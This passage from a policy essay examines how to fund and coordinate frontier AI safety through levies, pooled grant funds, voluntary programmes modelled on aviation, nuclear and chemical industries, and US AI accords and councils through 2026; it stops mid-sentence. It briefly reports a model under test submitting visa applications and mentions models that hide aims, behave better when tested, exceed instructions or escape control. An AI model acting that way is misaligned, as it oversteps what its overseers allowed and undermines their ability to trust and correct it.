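The weakness of voluntary funds is that any company can stay out and still read the results. Sematech first tried to address this by barring its suppliers from selling new equipment to non-members for a year. It dropped the rule in 1991 after outsiders and suppliers objected strongly. A safety fund could hardly use such a rule, since everyone is better off if the least careful developer gets the results too.

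A levy, a charge that the law imposes on every firm in an industry for a common purpose, removes the option of staying out. The economist Paul Romer proposed a version in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993), and Irwin and Klenow note that he cited Sematech as a prototype. It would work as follows:

1. Firms in an industry ask the government for a levy to pay for research that they all need.
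2. The government checks that the need is real and shared.
3. The firms vote. If enough of them agree, the government collects the levy from every firm, including those that voted against it.
4. Each firm chooses which of several research boards will receive its money, and firms can set up new boards if they dislike the existing ones.

The vote lets a company promise to pay only if its rivals do. Even developers tempted to free-ride are better off when all spend than when none does, so each would vote for a rule that bound them all, although none would spend alone. The choice of boards is meant to stop officials or a dominant company from controlling the research.

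A levy does not guarantee more research overall, because a company can pay it and cut its own research spending by the same amount. Competition among boards could also shift the money towards work that soon benefits individual firms. Irwin and Klenow cite Linda Cohen (1994), who similarly argued that government-supported research ventures concentrate on results that members can keep for themselves.

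### Research levies in American energy

American energy companies have tried both a voluntary fund and something close to a levy. A blackout in 1965 cut power to much of the north-eastern United States, and in the early 1970s senators considered a federal electricity research agency funded by a tax on power sales. The utilities responded by founding the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972. Membership was voluntary, but most large utilities joined. State regulators generally let them recover the dues from their customers, so membership cost them little.

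These conditions weakened in the 1990s, when federal and state governments began opening electricity to competition. Utilities that expected to compete on price no longer wanted to pay for research their rivals could use. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1996 that large utilities had cut their research spending by about a third in three years, from about $708 million in 1993 to about $476 million. EPRI began to let members pay for individual programmes instead of the whole portfolio. This kept some members from leaving, but it favoured work that would produce results early. Letting firms choose among boards, as Romer proposed, carries the same risk.

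The gas industry had a stronger arrangement. It founded the Gas Research Institute in 1976. Federal regulators approved a surcharge on gas carried by interstate pipelines to fund the institute, and reviewed its programme each year. At its peak, the surcharge raised just over $200 million a year, some of which paid for early work on extracting gas from coal seams and shale.

Competition undermined this arrangement too. Large customers who could buy gas from pipelines without the surcharge had a reason to switch, and pipelines that cut their prices to keep them had to absorb the charge. In 1998 the regulators approved a plan to phase out the surcharge. The institute merged with another gas research body in 2000, and the surcharge ended in 2004. Gas utilities set up voluntary programmes to continue some of the work, but these raised only a small fraction of what the surcharge had.

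Most of the research money was not replaced after the surcharge ended, so most of it had probably been additional. If companies had been paying the surcharge in place of research they wanted to do anyway, they should have gone back to funding that research themselves. Deregulation weakens this evidence, because it was reducing utilities' interest in research at the same time. Gas customers had also paid the surcharge through their bills, so the companies had never given up much of their own money.

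The threat of a federal tax was enough to make utilities create EPRI, but not to keep them paying once they began to compete with each other in the mid-1990s. AI developers already compete, and they have no regulator that would add their contributions to customers' bills, so a voluntary fund for AI safety would face the same problem from the start.

Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body is the nearest thing to a levy under discussion in AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, he expected most of its money to come from industry, because testing the largest models takes highly paid staff and a great deal of computing power. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel in the name of safety. A levy approved by vote would strengthen that complaint. If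 votes depended on sales, two or three companies could impose a charge on everyone else and choose most of the research.

A levy on sales would miss developers that give their models away or use their best ones only internally. A levy on computing power would reach both, and would fall most heavily on the companies training the largest models. Developers in other countries would not pay either levy. Both would need legislation, so an advisory council could propose a levy but not create one.

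### The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

Existing pooled funds in AI are voluntary. The largest one devoted to alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, new contributors had brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, foundations, and the Australian and Canadian governments also support the project.

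More than 800 research teams applied. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in subjects ranging from learning theory to economics. The grants average about £450,000 if the whole sum goes to these projects. An independent panel of reviewers scored the full proposals, and OpenAI had no say in the selection.

The first round may also be the last for a while. In February the British government promised a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and announced on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Universities can hire researchers for the length of one grant, but they will hesitate to build permanent teams on a fund that may not return.

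The AI Safety Fund is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023, and it has raised a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It has made two rounds of grants. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the second, which gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations in December 2025, about a year after the fund asked for proposals. The charity that ran the fund closed in 2025, so the Forum, whose members are the developers, now runs it directly and plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

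Both funds are very small compared with the developers' budgets. Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, or about $33 million a day, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would have covered those expenses for a little over a day, and the AI Safety Fund for about seven hours. Sematech's levy was 1 per cent of sales. A levy of 1 per cent on Anthropic's operating expenses would have raised $120 million in 2025.

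A newer and nominally much larger body is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) shows that the companies' share consists mainly of computing power, credits for using their models, and technical help. A credit worth £1 million to a customer costs the developer less than that to provide, and very little if it has idle chips. If its chips are fully booked, the credit displaces paying customers and the developer loses that revenue. The lab will begin with detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines. This would limit the damage if someone used AI to make a weapon, and would also help against natural diseases, but it does not make the models themselves safer.

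### Whether these funds add anything

Neither the Alignment Project nor the AI Safety Fund appears to have measured its additionality. Doing so would require estimating both whether the researchers would have found another sponsor and whether the contributors would have spent the money on safety anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to address the researchers' side in its separate Challenge Fund. According to the Institute's *Grants*, applicants should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This may deter a few researchers who already have funding, but every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant.

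Comparing funded projects with those that narrowly missed funding would provide better evidence. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for American medical research in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). Scientists who narrowly won a grant, typically worth about $1.7 million, published only about 7 per cent more over the next five years than those who narrowly missed one, partly because many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding, so grants may well make more difference to them. The Alignment Project could find out by following the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund.

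OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's grant as a way to fund more projects that reviewers had already approved. The £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects of average size. This account of the fund is plausible, but it does not establish what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money. The company had run its own $10 million programme of grants for outside alignment research from December 2023. If the new grant replaced another such programme, researchers gained an independent selection process but little extra money. To settle this, OpenAI and the other contributors would have to publish what they spent on safety, inside and outside the company, before and after they joined.

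## Voluntary safety programmes in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

Research from a common fund makes AI safer only if developers act on it. Three American industries have tried to get companies to work more safely through voluntary programmes. Commercial aviation used a joint body of government officials and companies, nuclear power used an institute owned by the utilities, and the chemical industry used a code of conduct run by a trade association. Flying and nuclear power became much safer. Chemical companies that adopted the code may have had fewer accidents, but the best evidence suggests that they polluted more than they would have without it.

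### How the aviation team chose its fixes

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Two national commissions then called for an 80 per cent cut in the accident rate within ten years. Government and industry had produced over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors. Yet the fatal accident rate of large airlines had barely changed in three decades. People disagreed about which ideas mattered most and who should pay for them, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%*.

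The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, gave them a way to settle this. Its members included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, as well as NASA, the Defense Department, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions. One official and one industry representative chaired it together, and each member sent someone senior enough to commit it to specific actions. Taking part was voluntary, but once members had agreed on something, they expected one another to do it. An FAA analyst who took part described the method in AeroSafety World (2007):

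1. Analysts list past accidents. The first list covered fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft from 1987 to 1996.
2. Experts take one type of accident, reconstruct the chain of events in each case and propose ways to break it. The first group studied ten crashes in which pilots had flown working aircraft into the ground, and proposed 106 fixes.
3. The experts score each fix by how much it would reduce the risk. A second group checks whether it is practical, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public.
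4. Members agree on a plan for each surviving fix, which states who will do what, by when and at what cost.
5. A permanent group of analysts tracks how widely airlines have adopted each fix and recalculates the remaining risk.

The ranking in the third step weights accidents by severity. Suppose the list contains three accidents with severity scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.6 in total. A cockpit alarm that would have cut the chance of the worst accident by 60 per cent, and done nothing about the others, removes 0.6 of the 1.6, or 37.5 per cent of the risk. A training course that would have made all three accidents 10 per cent less likely removes 10 per cent. If half the airlines have installed the alarm, the analysts credit the alarm with removing about 19 per cent of the risk.

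The groups working on crashes into the ground and on landing accidents reduced 298 proposed fixes to 13 projects. By October 2007, CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40 of them. It estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs, a return that gave airlines little reason to leave the spending to others.

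Paying for the fixes still caused friction. The FAA repeatedly promised to fund its share, but GAO found that some participants doubted it would. There was also no agreed way to move money to a better fix identified later.

### How much credit the team deserves

Estimates of the improvement range from 65 to 83 per cent. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported a 65 per cent fall in fatal crashes over the decade. AeroSafety World gives a 73 per cent reduction in risk, but this comes from CAST's own model, which assumes that each fix worked as well as the experts expected. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) puts the fall in the risk of death at 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The government originally aimed to reduce fatal accidents per flight hour, whereas the risk of death also falls when crashes kill fewer people. Whether the industry met the 80 per cent target therefore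 depends partly on the measure.

The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. One of the most important improvements was a warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of mountains and buildings. CAST can hardly take credit for its adoption, because airlines began installing it before CAST's experts finished their June 2000 report on crashes into such obstacles, and an FAA rule of March 2000 required it anyway.

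Still, CAST probably helped, since the accident rate fell sharply after three decades of little change and CAST had concentrated on the causes of most fatal crashes. Nobody can say how much it helped. Almost the whole industry took part, so there is no similar group of airlines to compare. Fatal accidents are also too rare to test a single fix, and by 2000 only one of the first five groups to put fixes into practice had chosen another way to measure its results.

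A later, smaller success is easier to credit to cooperation. As crashes became rare, CAST turned to records of ordinary flights and voluntary reports from crews. These showed that the mountain-warning system sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore it. Analysts found the causes, CAST adopted two fixes, and reports of false alarms fell. This effect could be measured because false alarms, unlike crashes, are common enough to count before and after a change.

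Airlines share such data because CAST keeps it confidential and the FAA does not punish honest mistakes that crews report. But FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch the airline more closely if it has not. In serious cases the FAA can stop an airline from flying.

Good data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since 2021. Lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had not acted on them, according to a Reuters report in Air Freight News. CAST has since become part of a broader US Aviation Safety Team, which is meant to bring senior decision-makers closer to the data, as SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements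 Plan* explains.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. Unlike CAST, INPO has no government officials as members.

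INPO's main work is inspection. Its staff, together with engineers borrowed from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant watching how people run it. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that INPO made these visits about every 17 months and held plants to standards above the legal minimum. INPO cannot give utilities orders. It sets objectives, lets each utility decide how to meet them and relies on pressure from other utilities.

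Joseph Rees described how that pressure worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO. INPO rates each plant and presents the ratings to the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant comes last has to face peers who know that an accident at that plant could close their own. INPO does not publish the ratings, so managers have less reason to hide problems from the inspectors.

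Bad ratings also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers plant damage and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Because the utilities share the insurer's losses, each has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO spent years pressing the Philadelphia Electric Company to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company gave way only after the shutdown, when INPO told its board that management had to change. Its two top executives left in 1988.

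The NRC mostly keeps its oversight separate from INPO's. In 1991 its inspectors had to read INPO's reports on the plants they oversaw, but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them. Yet GAO found two ways INPO's work had partly replaced the government's. In 1982 the NRC reduced one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar ones. And about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the warning reached utilities but not the public. An AI council could have the same effect if officials came to treat its private meetings as a substitute for their own testing and reporting.

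American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, largely because they spent less time shut down. The industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Their contributions are almost impossible to separate, because the NRC introduced many new rules after Three Mile Island and every utility joined INPO at about the same time.

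### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, is easier to evaluate because many companies never joined. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

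The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no required levels of pollution or safety. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and each member's chief executive signed an annual report to the association. A company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by 2000.

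*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted the releases by toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for a plant of its size and type.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same company over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this second test relied on few cases. They found no evidence in either test that the programme had reduced pollution. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while improving more slowly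 than non-members.

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead if companies join because they already find it hard to cut pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being examined. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the whole company to join without directly affecting releases from its Louisiana plant. If pollution from the Louisiana plant then changed, membership was the likely cause.

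They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this equals the loss of more than three years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, mostly found no effect on pollution relative to plant size, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some tests. But none of these studies found that members cut pollution more than non-members on average.

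King and Lenox suggested that a safety code could make a company behave worse, because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders, which puts less pressure on a careless one to improve. Developers who sit on an AI council could also face less pressure unless the council publishes what each of them does.

### Why accidents and pollution went different ways

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

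This estimate needs some caution. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) show that member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The large effect appears only after a statistical correction for the kind of company that joins. That effect implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other companies' plants. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

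If both findings are right, the same companies, following the same code with the same weak penalties, became safer but polluted more. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain this by the different incentives companies had to pursue each goal. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and raises insurance bills. Managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, and workers want to avoid them too. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and some of the chemicals involved had no legal limits, so a company might lose nothing by continuing to release them. The programme seems to have worked where it drew attention to something already in companies' interest.

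The association later strengthened its checks, requiring members from 2005 to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no significant effect. They also found no significant benefit from the programme as a whole between 1995 and 2010, so any early gain in safety may have faded or spread to other companies. But they cite other research in which members' pollution fell further than non-members' after certification began. Outside checks therefore seem to have helped more with pollution, which companies had less reason to reduce by themselves, than with accidents.

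### Five conditions compared

According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later concluded that effective programmes have outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The table compares the three programmes and frontier AI on five narrower conditions.

| Condition | CAST | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
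|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Crashes, which public investigators explain | Accidents and shutdowns | Accidents; pollution much less so | Some misuse and faults; hidden aims hard to detect |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| Penalty for lagging | Closer government inspection | Higher premiums, embarrassment, a word to the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None agreed among developers |
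| Measurable outcome | Accidents and deaths | Plant ratings and time shut down | Each company chose its own | No agreed measure of overall safety |
| Regulator in reserve | Can ground an airline | Can close a plant | Strong on some hazards, absent on others | Fines in the EU; no general licence in the US |

A shared reputation was clearly not enough to make a voluntary programme work. All three programmes began after disasters that damaged a whole industry. Chemical companies had as much reason as nuclear utilities to worry about each other's mistakes, yet their pollution did not fall faster than that of companies outside the programme. A shared reputation can even give companies a reason to spend on public relations instead of safety, because persuading people that an industry is safe may cost less than making it safer.

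It is harder to say which of the other conditions matters most, because CAST and INPO had nearly all of them. Responsible Care offers the best clue, since it used the same association, meetings and penalties to reduce both accidents and pollution. The difference in results must lie in what companies stood to lose from each, which depends partly on the law. In 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil. Its co-chairman said such a body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

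### Few accidents to learn from

CAST's ranking method needs a list of past disasters. For the worst AI risks, such as a model escaping human control and causing mass deaths, the list is empty, so every proposed fix would score zero. Experts could estimate the risks instead, but a developer could argue for estimates that favoured measures it had already taken.

CAST's runway experts studied near misses because few fatal accidents happened on runways. AI developers have many near misses to study, including jailbreaks and models that go beyond their instructions. A council could have experts reconstruct each case, list what might have stopped it and track which developers had adopted the remedies. Developers would learn about failures they had not yet had themselves, and the council would not need any power to compel them.

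Near misses are less informative in AI than in aviation. Aviation investigators have studied crashes long enough to know which small errors tend to come before one, but nobody yet knows which small errors come before a serious AI failure. Even in aviation, GAO warned that past accidents might not predict future ones as the industry changed, and AI changes much faster. An AI model may also behave better during tests, whereas a cockpit warning system works the same way whether or not an inspector is on board.

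INPO is a more useful precedent here because it started with only one major American accident to learn from. Its inspectors mainly judged how well people ran a plant, so they did not need a long record of failures. For its idea of good practice, INPO drew heavily on the US Navy, which had been running reactors since the 1950s. INPO's first president had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. Governments and banks have long experience of guarding secrets, so AI developers could borrow from them in the same way to protect model weights, but there is no older profession to borrow from for making sure that a model has no hidden aims.

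### Rivals in a race

When INPO began, each utility sold electricity in its own area at prices that state regulators set. A utility could therefore help another run its reactors better without losing customers. King and Lenox cite this lack of competition, along with INPO's small membership and the NRC's power, to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers and researchers.

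Companies can operate safely under competition. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power on the market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not and found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it. A plant that sells at market prices earns nothing while it is shut, which probably gave the new owners a reason to avoid problems that would shut it. Airlines also compete fiercely, yet those that share safety data account for 99 per cent of American commercial airline operations.

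In aviation and nuclear power, a company gains little by being less safe than its rivals. An airline that removed a warning system would save some money but attract no passengers. But an AI developer may win customers by cutting its testing short and releasing its model sooner, which makes longer testing more like pollution control in the chemical industry. A council modelled on CAST or INPO would therefore probably do better at spreading good security and sharing news of failures than at persuading members to test for longer.

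Developers' reputations are also less closely tied to one another than those of the utilities. When export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, its customers could turn to other developers. A serious accident could well bring new rules for the whole industry, but a smaller failure at one company may benefit its rivals.

### Competitors outside the body

American safety programmes have spread abroad even when foreign companies had no duty to follow them. China committed to 27 of CAST's fixes, according to AeroSafety World. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, reactor operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 and began inspecting one another's plants. Companies can therefore cooperate on safety even when their governments are political rivals.

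However, American and Chinese AI developers compete for customers, which American and Soviet power stations did not. The fixes that spread also had little effect on competition, so a Chinese airline could adopt an American landing procedure without falling behind. Chinese developers might adopt a council's methods for finding jailbreaks because these would not set them back either, but a delay that only American developers accepted would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

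Governments can also control foreign airlines more easily than foreign models. The FAA can keep an airline out of American airports if its home country does not supervise it properly. But anyone can download a foreign model once its developer has published the weights, and an American council would have no influence over what that developer had tested.

### No regulator to call

If a utility ignored INPO, INPO could go to the NRC. It did so twice, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An American AI council has no comparable agency to turn to. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but when the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic, there was no published standard of safe practice that a developer could have followed to avoid them. The utilities knew which practices the NRC might punish, so they could use INPO to stay well clear of those practices.

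Developers could penalise poor safety without a regulator by setting up a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities have, and basing premiums on peer inspections. Commercial insurers are trying to exclude AI losses, but a mutual insurer could cover the income a developer loses when a safety failure forces it to withdraw a model, much as the utilities' insurer covers long shutdowns. Members would share the cost of each other's carelessness, which would tie them together more closely than their reputations do now. A mutual insurer could not cover a catastrophe, though, and with so few members, one long withdrawal by a large developer could exhaust the fund. The companies with the best safety records would also have the least reason to join.

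## Councils and voluntary accords for frontier AI since 2023

Governments and AI developers have already created several bodies that resemble the proposed council, and some developers are planning another. The table compares them.

| Body | Members | What it can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council | Experts from business, universities and the public sector | Advise ministers | Closed in 2023 |
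| Frontier Model Forum | Developers only | Share information and publish technical advice | Active |
| US Homeland Security AI board | Company heads, officials, academics and campaigners | Advise the department | Closed in January 2025 |
| Super Intelligence Force | US officials and two outsiders | Advise the president and meet developers | Report due by February 2027 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so far | Set testing standards and certify auditors | Planned |

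None of these bodies appears to have set a goal for safety spending. Nor do the main accords that companies have signed since 2023.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models and to report publicly what the models could and could not do. The two commitments most closely related to spending were to invest in security to protect unreleased model weights and to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society, but the companies gave no amounts or dates for either.

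Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 53 per cent. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measured disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But rivals see the same public record as researchers do, and they could not tell a company that had spent $100 million on security from one that had spent nothing. The commitment therefore did little to solve an assurance problem, even if every company kept it.

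At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. The number of signatories later grew to 20. By the end of 2025, METR had found 12 companies with such a framework, some of which had missed the deadline. That is a fairly good result for a promise without penalties. It probably helped that anyone could check whether a framework had been published, and that writing one takes little work.

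### Two councils that governments closed

The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had much the same mix of members as a deliberation council. Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, set it up in April 2024 with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, a state governor, a White House science adviser, academics and civil rights leaders. He chose to leave out social media companies, and neither Meta nor Elon Musk had a seat.

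The board was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that listed voluntary responsibilities for each type of organisation. AI developers, for example, were asked to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and cloud companies were asked to watch for suspicious customers. The framework contained no budgets or deadlines. Two months later the Trump administration ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees. The board had lasted nine months, which was too short to show whether its members would follow their own recommendations.

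The UK AI Council, an expert committee that the British government set up in 2019, lasted longer and did publish something like a shared vision. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations, mostly about research, skills, data and the wider use of AI. The council wanted the government to permanently raise public investment in AI. Ministers published a ten-year national strategy eight months later, so the council may well have influenced public policy. But it did not try to steer frontier developers' budgets, and the government closed it in 2023 as ministers turned to the safety of the most capable models.

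The government in office could close either council at will. A company has little reason to plan three years of research around a council's vision if the next minister can close the council with a letter. Parliament or Congress could make a council harder to close by establishing it in law, though a hostile minister could still stop calling meetings.

### Developers meeting without officials

The Frontier Model Forum has outlasted both councils. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Five days earlier, they had made their commitments to the White House, which included setting up or joining such a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical advice, such as how to test models for biological risks, and runs the small AI Safety Fund.

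In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A company gives up almost nothing by warning others about a new jailbreak, and the warning may prevent an accident that would embarrass the whole industry. Sharing budgets is more sensitive because a rival could use them to work out a company's plans, and competition law makes such exchanges risky. The Forum has not published its members' safety spending or proposed a common target.

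### How the 2026 accord came about

Mark Zuckerberg got the idea for the White House accord of 29 September 2026 while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text.

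In Japan, ministry officials wrote the council's documents and industry saw them late. Here a company wrote the first draft, which makes it more likely that the signatories meant what they signed, but also that they signed only what suited them. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

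1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

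The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. None of these commitments is legally binding. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a clean report from one company's auditor may mean much less than a clean report from another's.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the White House meeting, but their companies did not sign. Of these, Microsoft and Amazon are the most important, because both train their own models and rent out much of the computing power on which other developers depend.

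The signatories were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Anthropic, for instance, had said it would place independent evaluators inside the company. A company that had no outside auditor and no board committee for safety had more to do under the accord.

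### The Super Intelligence Force sets dates

Trump first spoke of appointing about ten people to watch over the accord, but on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force instead. Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Hindustan Times reported that the force's chair, Jay Clayton, expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve deal with risk. Clayton ran the SEC during Trump's first term. The four layers resemble company accounting, where managers set financial controls, outside auditors test them and a board committee reads the results.

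A model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force, which had not yet held an official meeting, then told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders added that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", which developers may have read as a threat of measures like the export controls of June.

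The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report is due within 120 days, by about 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of and accountability for models. Members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The charter does propose examining whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking to the government. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is building a system to receive such reports, and Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a working group on the accord.

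On 3 December the task force's leaders met representatives of all six signatories. The accord had contained no dates, and the companies now accepted several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

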